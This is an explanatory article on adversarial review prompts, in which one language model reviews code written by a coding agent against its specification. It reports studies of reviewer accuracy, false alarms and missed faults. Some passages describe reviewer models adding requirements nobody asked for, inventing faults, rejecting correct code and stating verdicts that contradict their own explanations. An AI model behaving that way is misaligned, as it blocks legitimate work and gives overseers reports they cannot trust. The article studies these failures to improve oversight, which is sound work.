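# Adversarial review prompts that check agent-written code against its specification: how well they work and where they miss

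## What is an adversarial review prompt, and what counts as a mismatch with the specification?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a program before it goes into use and looks for faults. Companies have used it as a formal procedure since at least the 1970s. Fagan described IBM's version in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). A team of about four people went through every piece of logic in a design or program at least once, with the design documents at hand, and noted each error without stopping to work out a fix.

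A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands. It writes a program from a *specification*, the written statement of what the code must do, which may be an issue in a bug tracker, a task description or a list of acceptance criteria. Here the agent is the *writer*, and the language model that judges its code is the *reviewer*. An *adversarial review prompt* is an instruction to the reviewer to assume that the code may be wrong and to search for evidence against it. The reviewer mainly looks for *mismatches*, places where the code omits, contradicts or goes beyond what the specification requires.

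### From specification to approval

Suppose that an online shop wants a discount rule and gives a coding agent this specification:

> An order of 100 or more gets 10% off. Gift cards never get a discount. The program logs each discount.

The writer returns a short function. It takes the value of the ordinary goods in the order and the value of any gift cards the customer is buying:

```python
def amount_due(goods, gift_cards):
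    total = goods + gift_cards
    if total > 100:
        total = total - 0.10 * goods
    return round(total)
```

The user or a script now saves the changed lines (a *diff*) and opens a *fresh session*, a new conversation in which the reviewer does not see how the code was written. The reviewer receives the specification, the diff and the prompt, and returns a list of *findings*, each claiming one fault. For each finding, the writer or a person either fixes the code or rejects the claim. The reviewer may then look at the new version before somebody approves the change or sends it back.

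Teams implement these steps differently. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides, sets out a strict protocol in which only the writer may edit files. The reviewer numbers its findings and grades them by severity, and the writer answers each one exactly once, by changing the code, pushing back with evidence, promising to investigate, or acknowledging a minor point. If a serious objection remains after the last permitted round, the dispute goes to a human, because reaching the limit does not count as approval. A smaller open-source command, fancybread's */review-code*, returns a single verdict of pass, fail or warning, followed by a list of violations.

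### An adversarial prompt beside a neutral one

A neutral prompt can be as short as "Review this code." An adversarial one for the shop might run:

> Below are a specification and the lines of code that a programmer changed to meet it. Assume the code may be wrong. For each requirement, search for an input that makes the code violate it. Also report any behaviour that the specification doesn't require. For each finding, quote the requirement if there is one, name the line and give an input that exposes the fault. Ignore style. If you find no evidence of a fault, say so.

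The two prompts differ in more than attitude. The neutral prompt gives the reviewer no specification, so it can only compare the function with general ideas of good code, and by that standard `total > 100` is fine. The longer prompt supplies the specification, defines what counts as a finding, and requires an input as proof. Its adversarial part is the instruction to assume the code is wrong and look for the error. If a team switches from the neutral prompt to the longer one and catches more faults, it cannot tell whether the adversarial instruction or the specification helped. To isolate the effect of the adversarial instruction, an experimenter would have to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

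Published prompts differ widely in how hard they push the reviewer to find problems. Anthropic's *Best practices*, the guide to its coding agent Claude Code, advises users to limit findings to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. It explains that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that fixing them all adds needless layers of code and tests for cases that cannot happen. BMad Method's *Adversarial Review*, the documentation for a set of agent workflows, instead forbids an empty report and requires a reviewer that finds nothing to analyse the work again or explain why. It tells users to expect invented problems under this rule and leaves it to a person to filter them out.

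The label also covers reviews that can challenge the specification itself. According to *codex-plugin-cc* (2026), OpenAI's plugin for running its Codex agent inside Claude Code has an ordinary review command and a separate adversarial one that questions design decisions and tests assumptions. An adversarial reviewer of this kind might ask whether the shop should tie discounts to order size at all, even if the code matches the specification.

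### Two documented uses

Google added an adversarial step to its coding agent Jules in August 2025. According to Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, a component called the critic receives the finished patch with its description and makes one overall judgement in a single pass. It returns its objections to Jules rather than fixing the code itself. Jules revises the patch, and the cycle can repeat until the critic has no more objections. The user sees the code only after this process ends. One fault the critic is meant to catch is a change that compiles but silently drops a required field. The first version of the critic used no tools, so its work was *reading-only review*, in which the reviewer cannot run the code or any test. Korevec and colleagues call the step "adversarial review", but they do not publish the prompt or any figure for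 how many faults it catches.

In a course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, students run a language model as a reviewer and judge its findings. From the third week, every *pull request* (a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the shared code) gets one review from a fellow student and one from a language model. UW-Madison DSI's *Guide* requires a student other than the author to run the model in a fresh session and give it the changed lines, the issue or specification, and any relevant record of design decisions. The prompt's instructions begin with "Be skeptical" and state that false alarms are better than missed problems. The student must then mark each finding as valid or not and justify the mark. If the model flags a possible way for an attacker to insert commands into a database query, for instance, the student may answer that the query is safe because it passes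 its inputs as separate parameters.

The course prompt also asks how the code would behave at ten times the scale and whether a new developer would understand it in three months. These questions can reveal useful problems, but the problems are mismatches only if the specification sets requirements for speed or readability. Some workflows check compliance with the specification separately from other aspects of the code. UT Austin's *Superpowers* teaches students to check the changed lines against the approved design and plan before assessing the quality of the implementation, and a sample policy in Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* has separate passes for bugs, security and compliance with the specification.

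### What the reviewer gets to see

Giving the reviewer only the changed lines is easiest, but it can mislead. In the shop's program, the log entry might come from another function, in an unchanged file, that calls `amount_due`. A reviewer without that file could report a missing log that exists. The UT Austin protocol therefore gives the reviewer read-only access to the rest of the repository, along with a recorded diff so that the change under review stays fixed during each round.

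Planning documents can matter as much as code in a review. In the sample review on Anthropic's course page, a new panel on an insurer's website fetches data every time the page redraws. The code works, but the plan for the feature requires the panel to keep a stored copy of the data, because the older system behind it allows only 50 requests a second. A reviewer who saw only the changed lines would have had no reason to object.

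Tests are a third possible input. A suite that tries orders of 50 and 150 passes because the shop's function correctly returns 50 and 135. A reviewer that takes the passing suite as proof would approve code with three faults. The *Superpowers* slides state more generally that passing tests cannot show that the team built the right feature. If the reviewer can write and run its own tests, it can try an order of exactly 100, but the review is then no longer reading-only.

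Sources disagree most about whether the reviewer should see the writer's own report on its work. UT Austin advises students to withhold it, arguing that the writer's diagnosis anchors the reviewer. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents* similarly argues for reviewing in a fresh session, because the conversation that produced the code still contains the earlier choices, and the easiest way to continue it is to agree with them. Anthropic also recommends showing the reviewer the diff and the criteria without the reasoning behind them. Google's critic, however, does receive the patch's description. A description can help when the specification is thin, because it tells the reviewer what the writer was trying to do, but it can also lead the reviewer to accept a mistake. The slides give arguments for their advice but report no experiment on it.

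### Contradiction, omission and unrequested behaviour

The third line of the shop's function contains a *contradiction* of its specification. The discount should apply from 100 upwards, but the code applies it only above 100, so a customer with 100 of ordinary goods pays 100 instead of 90. One character causes the fault, which appears only when the value is exactly 100.

The missing log is an *omission*, a requirement that no code fulfils. Omissions are hard to find by reading the function from top to bottom, since every line present may be correct. The reviewer has to start from the requirements and look for the code that fulfils each one.

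Rounding to a whole number is *unrequested behaviour*. An order of 101 should cost 90.90, but the function charges 91. To catch this, the reviewer must work in the opposite direction, starting from each piece of code and looking for a requirement that would justify it. People disagree more about unrequested behaviour than about the other mismatches, because programmers add harmless things all the time and a specification that forbade them all would be endless. This rounding is hard to defend because it changes what customers pay.

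Fagan made the same division long before language models wrote code. He counted deviations from specifications as errors, and his checklist for inspectors sorts its questions under Missing, Wrong and Extra. In one insurance program he reports on, most of the logic errors that inspectors found were missing logic. Code from language models has the same faults, sometimes together. One task in *RealBench* (2026), a benchmark for generating whole repositories, called for an auditor to check text and its accompanying data in a database. The model wrote functions for creating and deleting collections and for clearing out orphaned identifiers, but it omitted the audit, which was the point of the task.

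### When the specification leaves the answer open

Some disagreements about the shop's function can't be resolved from the specification. Take an order of 120 that includes 40 of gift cards. If gift cards count towards the threshold, the order qualifies, the 80 of ordinary goods earns a discount of 8, and the customer pays 112. If they don't count, only 80 goes towards the threshold, which is too little, and the customer pays the full 120. Both readings are consistent with the rule that gift cards never get a discount. The function returns 112 because the writer happened to add the two amounts before testing the total.

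This is an *ambiguity*, and a careful reviewer should report it as a question for the shop. If nobody asks, the code will follow an interpretation that nobody deliberately chose. The *Superpowers* slides give another example, a request to add retries to a network client. The request doesn't specify, among other things, which failures should trigger a retry or whether the limit counts attempts or elapsed time.

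Models tend to meet a specification better when it is more explicit. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares the contents of specifications with models' success on *hidden tests*, which are scoring tests that the models do not see. The odds of success were 2.80 times as high when a specification stated functional requirements explicitly, 2.62 times as high when it stated negative requirements, such as the ban on discounting gift cards, and 1.99 times as high when it stated tie-breaking rules. These are associations, so they do not prove that adding a sentence to a specification would raise the odds by that much.

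Ambiguity also makes a reviewer harder to score. A reviewer that objects to the function's answer for the mixed order is wrong if the hidden tests expect 112 and right if they expect 120. Sometimes the specification is out of date. In *Iterative Review*, Zhang and Xia tell teams to update the written prompt before they change the logic, and to keep the two consistent afterwards. Otherwise, a reviewer may flag correct new code for departing from an old requirement.

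### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A reviewer raises a *false alarm* when it rejects correct code or reports a fault that is not real. A *missed fault* occurs when it accepts faulty code or fails to report a real fault. These terms are clearer here than "false positive" and "false negative", which researchers use in opposite senses. In the UW–Madison guide, a false positive is a finding that turns out not to be a problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses the same term for a faulty program that the reviewer accepted.

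An invented batch of 100 programs, half of them faulty, shows how the measures work:

| | Reviewer rejects the code | Reviewer accepts the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is faulty** | Fault caught: 40 | Missed fault: 10 |
| **Code is correct** | False alarm: 30 | Correct code accepted: 20 |

*Recall* is the share of real faults that the reviewer catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of its rejections that are right, here 40 out of 70, or 57%. *F1* combines them as their harmonic mean:

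F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for this batch is 67%. A reviewer that rejected all 100 programs without reading them would have the same F1, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. An adversarial prompt may simply make a reviewer reject more programs, so a high recall or F1 means little unless we also know how much correct code the reviewer rejected.

Precision also depends on what share of the programs are faulty. Suppose only 10 of the 100 are, and the reviewer still catches 80% of faulty programs and rejects 60% of correct ones. It then catches 8 faulty programs and rejects 54 correct ones, so precision drops to 13%. Precision measured on a test set that is half faulty can therefore overstate a reviewer's precision on mostly correct code.

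Other studies count individual findings. Suppose a reviewer of the shop's function reports four faults: the wrong threshold, the missing log, a gift-card discount that the code never gives, and a missing check for negative amounts that the specification doesn't require. The first two are real, so the reviewer has found two of the three real faults (recall 67%), and two of its four findings are correct (precision 50%). This method has no count of true negatives, because nobody can list all the faults that a reviewer rightly did not report. It can also disagree with scoring by verdict. If a reviewer rejected the function solely because of the imaginary gift-card discount, its verdict would count as correct even though its only finding was wrong.

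### How common the practice is

Review by models is now widespread, though it is unclear how much of it uses adversarial prompts. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. It drew 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 325 completed it. Among respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The reported figure does not separate reviews done in a fresh session from those done in the session that wrote the code.

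In an earlier 2026 report from LeadDev, 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% the year before. The 28% and 47% figures come from different surveys, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

Kerner reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% always or usually have a human verify what an AI review tool flags. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, which they would need to do to know what their reviewers miss.

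## How often is the verdict right when the reviewer only reads the code?

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen, March 2026) tested how well five language models judge code without running it. Each model read a written task and a short Python function, then judged whether the function did what the task required. None of the prompts told the models to assume that the code was wrong, so the results apply to review by a model in general, not adversarial prompts in particular.

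### One correct and one faulty program for each task

The more than 700 tasks came from three public benchmarks. HumanEval is a set of 164 small hand-written problems, MBPP is a larger collection of basic exercises, and QuixBugs is a set of 40 classic algorithms with one known defect each. Every task had a correct program and a faulty one, for a total of more than 1,400 programs.

QuixBugs already contains a correct and a faulty version of each program. For HumanEval, the authors used an existing set of *planted faults*, which are faults put into code deliberately to test detection. For MBPP, they took the faulty opening of a function from another collection and joined it to the rest of the correct solution. Because both programs in a pair share a description, the authors could measure false alarms and missed faults on the same tasks.

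The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. Each worked under three prompts:

- The shortest asks whether the code meets the requirement and allows only yes or no.
- The second asks for the same verdict and then a brief explanation.
- The fullest asks for the verdict and, if it is no, for an explanation that points to particular lines or conditions, followed by a corrected program. It also tells the model to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints.

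### Error rates under the three prompts

The paper's "false negative" is a false alarm in the terms used here, and its "false positive" is a missed fault. Translated, the rates for two of the models are as follows, in per cent:

| Model and prompt | HumanEval: correct code rejected | HumanEval: faulty code accepted | MBPP: correct code rejected | MBPP: faulty code accepted | QuixBugs: correct code rejected |
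|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 26.2 | 2.44 | 35.9 | 3.70 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 58.5 | 0.00 | 74.1 | 0.00 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation and fix | 73.2 | 0.00 | 87.9 | near 0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | 26.2 | 2.44 | 58.5 | 6.57 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with explanation | 34.1 | 1.21 | 55.7 | 6.94 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with explanation and fix | 36.0 | 0.61 | 62.3 | 5.44 | 50.0 |

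Both models rarely accepted a faulty program but often rejected a correct one. GPT-4o's verdicts changed more between prompts. On HumanEval, the fullest prompt led it to accept no faulty programs, down from four, but to reject 120 correct ones, up from 43. On MBPP, it accepted 19 faulty programs with the shortest prompt, and the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451 with the fullest.

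The other three models were less cautious about faulty code, or worse at judging it. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected between 22.5% and 39.6% of correct programs, depending on the benchmark and prompt, and accepted up to 22.5% of faulty ones. Mistral Small accepted 40% of the faulty QuixBugs programs with both shorter prompts. Llama 3.1 8B rejected at least half of the correct programs on every benchmark, and 91.9% on MBPP with an explanation.

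According to the paper's abstract, more detailed prompts cause more misjudgements. But only the fullest prompt produced more false alarms than the shortest one in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding only a request for an explanation had mixed effects. With Mistral, it lowered the false alarm rate on all three benchmarks, for instance from 60.9% to 47.8% on MBPP, but more than doubled the share of faults missed on HumanEval.

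The paper's text and tables are inconsistent in places. In the text, Claude rejects 36.0% of correct HumanEval programs under both longer prompts, but the main results table lists 34.1% for the prompt that asks only for an explanation. Two of the tables differ by more. With the fullest prompt, Claude rejects 36.0% of correct HumanEval programs and accepts 0.61% of faulty ones in the main results table, but 46.0% and 1.9% in a second table, where that prompt is the baseline for a filter that runs the model's proposed fix. The rates above come from the main results table, except GPT-4o's false alarm rates on HumanEval and MBPP with the fullest prompt, which come from the text and are consistent with the counts given there.

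### What a rejection is worth when most code is correct

Half of the programs in the test were faulty. If a team's coding agent usually wrote correct code, a smaller share of the programs the reviewer flagged would be faulty, even with the same error rates.

If 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviews them with the fullest prompt, making errors at the same rates as on HumanEval, it accepts 0.61% of the faulty changes and rejects about 99 of them. It also rejects 36.0% of the 900 correct changes, which is 324. Of its 423 rejections, 99 are right, a precision of 23%, so a developer who follows up every rejection would find nothing wrong about three times out of four.

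On code and faults like these, the reviewer's acceptances would be much more reliable than its rejections. It accepts 576 correct changes and about one faulty one.

With the shortest prompt, the reviewer would catch about 98 of the 100 faulty changes and reject 236 correct ones. With the fullest prompt, it would catch roughly two more faults and reject 88 more correct changes. A bank might accept that trade-off for its payment code, but a team that ships dozens of small changes a day probably would not. The fullest prompt is harder to justify at Claude's MBPP rates, where its precision falls to 14%, compared with 10% for rejecting changes at random.

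### Stricter or more discerning

Signal detection theory gives a way to tell whether a reviewer that misses fewer faults has become more discerning or merely rejects more code.

Imagine that the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each program looks. Correct programs spread out in a bell curve around some low value, faulty programs in another bell curve around a higher value, and the curves overlap. The reviewer rejects every program above a certain threshold. If it lowers the threshold it catches more faults and raises more false alarms, but the curves stay where they are. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

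d' = z(share of faulty code rejected) − z(share of correct code rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. A reviewer that rejects at random has a d' of 0. The formula assumes that both curves have the same width, which nobody has checked for these models.

On MBPP with the shortest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 93.43% of faulty programs and 58.5% of correct ones:

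d' = 1.509 − 0.215 = 1.294

With the fullest prompt it rejected 94.56% and 62.3%:

d' = 1.604 − 0.313 = 1.291

Sensitivity is about 1.29 both times. The longer prompt made the model somewhat stricter and no more discerning. The paper does not calculate d', but its main results table contains enough to do so for four of the five models. Each cell gives the value under the shortest prompt and then under the fullest:

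| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6, then 2.9 | 1.3, then 1.3 | 1.9, then 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0, then 2.0 | 1.7, then 1.7 | 1.4, then 1.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1.9, then 1.7 | 1.3, then 1.1 | 0.5, then 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8, then 0.5 | 1.1, then 0.9 | 0.5, then −0.2 |

Claude's d' on HumanEval is the only one that rises noticeably, and the rise depends on very few programs. Its missed-fault rate of 0.61% is one program out of 164. If Claude had missed two, its d' would have been 2.6, the same as with the shortest prompt. The rates in the paper's second table give a d' of about 2.2, which is lower than with the shortest prompt. Llama's d' on QuixBugs is negative because, with the fullest prompt, it rejected correct programs more often (77.5%) than faulty ones (70.0%).

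GPT-4o is not in the table because it missed no HumanEval faults under the fullest prompt, which makes its d' infinite. The usual correction counts half a missed fault instead of zero, and would put its d' at about 2.1, down from 2.6. On these tasks, asking for an explanation and a fix did not improve the reviewer's judgement, though a strict prompt may still be useful to a team that wants strictness.

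### Why the models rejected correct code

The authors sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave when they rejected a correct program. Four kinds of claim account for 87.2% of them.

*Unsupported logic errors* make up 48.2%. The model claims that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often without giving an input on which it would fail. *Added requirements*, such as a check for negative amounts in the online shop's discount function, make up 14.1%. *Boundary errors*, in which the model claims that a correct comparison is off by one, make up 13.2%. The model *misread the specification* in another 11.7%, for example by mistaking one constraint for another.

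The models rarely complained about speed, style or rounding. They objected to how the code functioned, as the prompts asked, but their objections were false. A false claim about what code does is harder to dismiss at a glance than a remark about variable names.

These four kinds were the most common for every model. GPT-4o made boundary claims comparatively often, while Llama was especially prone to logic errors and added requirements. The authors suggest making the reviewer cite the requirement it thinks the code violates and give a concrete input and output as a counterexample. This rule directly targets the largest category, but they did not test it.

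### Right rejections with wrong explanations

If a reviewer correctly rejects a program but explains the fault wrongly, the writer may fix the wrong thing. To check the explanations, the authors took the faulty programs that each model had correctly rejected under the fullest prompt. They gave GPT-4o the model's explanation and the known fault, and asked whether the explanation matched the fault's type and symptom.

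The models' explanations gave the right symptom in more than 90% of cases for every model on every benchmark, but they named the right type of fault much less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the right type in 65.0% of cases on HumanEval, 75.2% on MBPP and 57.9% on QuixBugs, and GPT-4o did so in 59.1%, 70.8% and 58.3%. The models did best when the code lacked a necessary step, naming the right type in 81% of cases. When the code contained an extra step, they named the wrong type in 55% of cases.

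One example shows how an explanation can score well on the symptom but not on the fault. A function counts the digits of a number by shortening it until it reaches 0, but in the faulty version the loop stops at 12. The explanation is right that 12345 would give a wrong count, but it describes the fault as missing digit-counting logic, when only one value is wrong. It also predicts an incorrect result for 11223305. If the loop removes one digit at a time, that number goes from 112 to 11 without ever being 12, so the program would hang rather than return an incorrect result. The paper counts the symptom in this explanation as correctly identified, so the high symptom scores may overstate how well the models identify symptoms.

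The authors also had GPT-4o check whether each model's explanations supported its verdicts, and most did. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it rejected the code and then described it as acceptable. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself in 147 cases, and in 88% of them it accepted the code and then described a fault, which a script that reads only the verdict would miss.

### Short functions and thin descriptions

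These programs are small, self-contained functions. A real change can depend on other files, stored data and outside services, none of which appear in the test. Most of the faults were planted or already known, and they may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes a current coding agent makes.

Some of the false alarms may not be mistakes. MBPP describes many tasks in a single sentence. A request to count the digits of a number doesn't specify how to handle 0, and a loop that stops at 0 counts no digits for it. A reviewer could reasonably reject the official solution for this, but the benchmark would record a false alarm. The authors acknowledge that an official solution may follow one of several valid readings. The lack of detail could explain part of the gap between Claude's 58.5% on MBPP and its 26.2% on HumanEval, where the descriptions are fuller.

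GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct MBPP programs under one prompt and 87.9% under a longer one. The descriptions and programs stayed the same, so they can't easily explain the rise. At most, the longer prompt may have led the model to apply a stricter standard for meeting the task, a possibility the authors raise.

The percentages also vary between tests. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, had already tried the same three kinds of prompt on correct programs from the same benchmarks. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval solutions with the shortest prompt, 78.0% when also asked for an explanation and 89.0% when asked for a fix as well. In the 2026 test, its rates were 26.2%, 58.5% and 73.2%. Rejections again rose with each added request, but the rates were 16 to 21 percentage points lower. Since the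 authors wrote only one version of each prompt, nobody knows how much of the difference between prompts comes from what they ask for and how much from their wording.

Age is a further limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest of the five models, and its successors have replaced it.

### A similar test on newer models

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, ran the closest replication. It used Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, instead of Python, but the design was similar. The reviewer received a specification and one module at a time, had no tools, and judged each module correct or faulty. It could also abstain. The test had 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules. In 97 pairs, the fault was a real failure of a code-writing model, and engineers wrote the other 17 by hand. Simulation confirmed every label.

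Here are the rates for seven of the twelve reviewers, in per cent:

| Reviewer | Correct modules rejected | Faulty modules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 1.8 |

Reviewers still lean towards rejection, with 325 false alarms and 59 missed faults across all twelve. But the best reviewers no longer reject a quarter or more of correct code. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 missed the same share of faults, but Haiku rejected only two correct modules while GPT-5.4 rejected 33. Their d' values are about 3.9 and 2.4, so they differ in how well they tell faulty code from correct code, not in how strict they are. In a batch of 1,000 changes with 100 faulty ones, about 86% of Haiku's rejections would be right,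 compared with about 27% of GPT-5.4's. Haiku's figure is based on only two false alarms, however, and its true false-alarm rate could well be several times higher.

Newer or larger models were not always better reviewers. The older o4-mini rejected 15.8% of correct modules, about half of GPT-5.4's rate, and extra thinking time did not change Haiku's accuracy. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement over the Python results comes from the models, since the language, tasks and prompt all differ. Most of the Verilog tasks also come from a public benchmark that may have been in the models' training data.

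When Mahmud read the false alarms, he found that reviewers misapplied rules of the language, objected to newer but legal constructs, and invented requirements about timing, resets or coding conventions. These invented requirements closely resemble the ones added in the Python study. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help, because all five agreed in 93% to 94% of cases, so a second run of the same reviewer would mostly repeat its false alarms.

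The experiment also gives a reason to doubt the low missed-fault rates in the Python study. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real fault and a planted one that changed a single operator or value. In 504 reviews of each kind, the twelve reviewers missed the real fault 28 times and the planted one 9 times. He suggests that a planted fault stands out as one odd token, while code containing a model's own mistake looks right throughout. The false-alarm rate hardly changed, at 22% and 21%, because the correct programs were the same.

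The accuracy of the labels affected the results as much as the choice of model. In six further pairs, the module labelled faulty was equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handles timing. These six pairs accounted for half of all apparent missed faults before they were removed.

The explanations were correct more often than in the Python study. Two models from different companies, with a third to settle disputes, judged that 94% of correct rejections named the real defect, and a person checked every explanation the models had marked as false. Weaker reviewers did worse. For example, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty modules but explained the fault correctly in only 41% of them. However, the two studies used different criteria. One required the explanation to match a broad category of fault, and the other required it to identify the defect.

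Some larger benchmarks of models as judges set an easier task than reviewing a single change, where a team has no correct version to compare it with. *CodeJudgeBench*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, tests 26 models on judging code generation, code repair and unit tests by having them rank competing answers. Most of the reviewers in the Verilog study also did better when they saw the correct and faulty modules side by side.

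### Reasoning before the verdict

In all three prompts of the Python study, the verdict comes first. A language model writes its answer in order, so unless it reasons privately beforehand, an explanation that follows the verdict cannot affect the verdict. The extra false alarms must then come from the request itself, which the model reads before it answers. Perhaps asking for a fix suggests to the model that the code is wrong.

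Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation. He then put the explanation first and told the model to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step before deciding. For three models that normally gave short answers, the share of correct verdicts rose by 11 to 16 percentage points, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. GPT-4.1 went from 70% to 86%. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

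He also tested each of the two changes alone on those three models. Putting the explanation before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the logic but still give the verdict first tripled the length of their answers and lowered accuracy by about a point. Accuracy rose most when he made both changes. In 15 responses to the standard prompt, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. For example, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, accepted a circuit and then wrote that it was faulty because it computed the wrong logical operation. When the reasoning came first, all 15 verdicts were correct.

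Jin and Chen proposed two prompts in 2025 to reduce false alarms. One tells the reviewer to list the obligations in the requirement and check the code against each. The other tells it to summarise what the program should do, then what the code does, and compare the two. Across three models and three benchmarks, the models accepted more correct code with these prompts than with the shortest one in 14 of 18 comparisons. With the second prompt, GPT-4o's acceptance rate on HumanEval rose from 52.4% to 85.4%. Jin and Chen attribute the gains to separating understanding from fault-finding and not requiring a fix. But both prompts also put the reasoning before the verdict, and the Verilog results suggest that this may account for much of the gain. The 2025 test contained no faulty code, so a reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show whether the reviewers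 became better at telling correct code from faulty code or just more lenient.

### When the lean reverses

Reviewers can also accept too much. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. The models could run code and write their own tests, so this was not reading-only review. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. All nine combinations of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the 55 wrong patches. Across all combinations, the models wrongly rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews (9%).

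Haiku 5.5 reviewed code in both experiments. It accepted 3.5% of the faulty Verilog modules when it only read the code, and between 51% and 78% of the wrong Django patches when it had tools. The patches were harder to judge because all of them had already passed the tests of a well-known benchmark, and the wrong ones failed only a stricter set. The patch review prompt also allowed a failing verdict only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, which discourages rejections when the reviewer is in doubt.

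The reviewers rejected 41% of wrong patches and 9% of correct ones, pooled over the nine combinations, which gives a d' of about 1.15. That is close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1.29 on MBPP, although Sonnet rejected most of the correct programs there and these reviewers accepted most of the wrong patches. The comparison is rough because the nine combinations reviewed the same 90 patches and the labels are open to dispute. Shen and colleagues report that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. A reviewer that accepted one of those patches may have read the specification correctly.

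## Does telling the reviewer to attack the code make it find more?

An adversarial review prompt usually changes several things at once. Suppose a team already gives its reviewer the online shop's specification and a neutral request to check the discount function. It could then add any of these lines:

- **A hostile tone:** "This code is probably broken. Tear it apart."
- **A demand for evidence:** "For each fault, quote the requirement and give an input that exposes it."
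- **A targeted question:** "What does the function charge for an order of exactly 100?"

The hostile line contains no information about the shop, so it may make the reviewer look harder or just object more. The demand for evidence makes a false claim harder to write. The targeted question leads the reviewer to the fault, because anyone who works out the answer will see that the discount is missing.

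Experiments have only partly tested each change. In the closest controlled test of tone, reviewers looked for security holes without a specification. The main test of a rule requiring evidence also changed other instructions. Targeted questions had by far the largest effect, but that experiment did not count false alarms.

### Suspicious wording on the same files

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 497 source files from open-source projects, asking whether each file was vulnerable. Of these files, 247 had a publicly recorded vulnerability, and the other 250 had one that developers had already fixed. Each model judged the files under three prompts: a neutral one, one suggesting that vulnerabilities might exist, and one asserting that the file had a particular type of vulnerability. The task instructions and answer format stayed the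 same.

Here is the share of files that each model flagged, in per cent:

| Model | Neutral: vulnerable | Neutral: fixed | "May exist": vulnerable | "May exist": fixed | Asserted: vulnerable | Asserted: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 90.7 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
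| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 | 68.4 | 43.7 | 43.2 | 83.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 90.9 | 97.0 | 92.1 |

Five of the models flagged more than 93% of the vulnerable files however the prompt was worded, so a suspicious prompt could add almost nothing. They also flagged at least 88% of the fixed files.

Oddly, hinting that vulnerabilities might exist lowered the share of files Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged by about 25 percentage points, while asserting that they did exist raised it by about 14. Each time, the rates for vulnerable and fixed files moved together and d' stayed between 0.0 and 0.1, so neither wording helped the model tell the two apart. The fuller prompts in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* likewise led GPT-4o to reject more of the MBPP programs, both faulty and correct.

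The only possible improvement was that Sonnet 4.5 had a lower rate on fixed files when the prompt asserted a vulnerability, but the change was not statistically significant.

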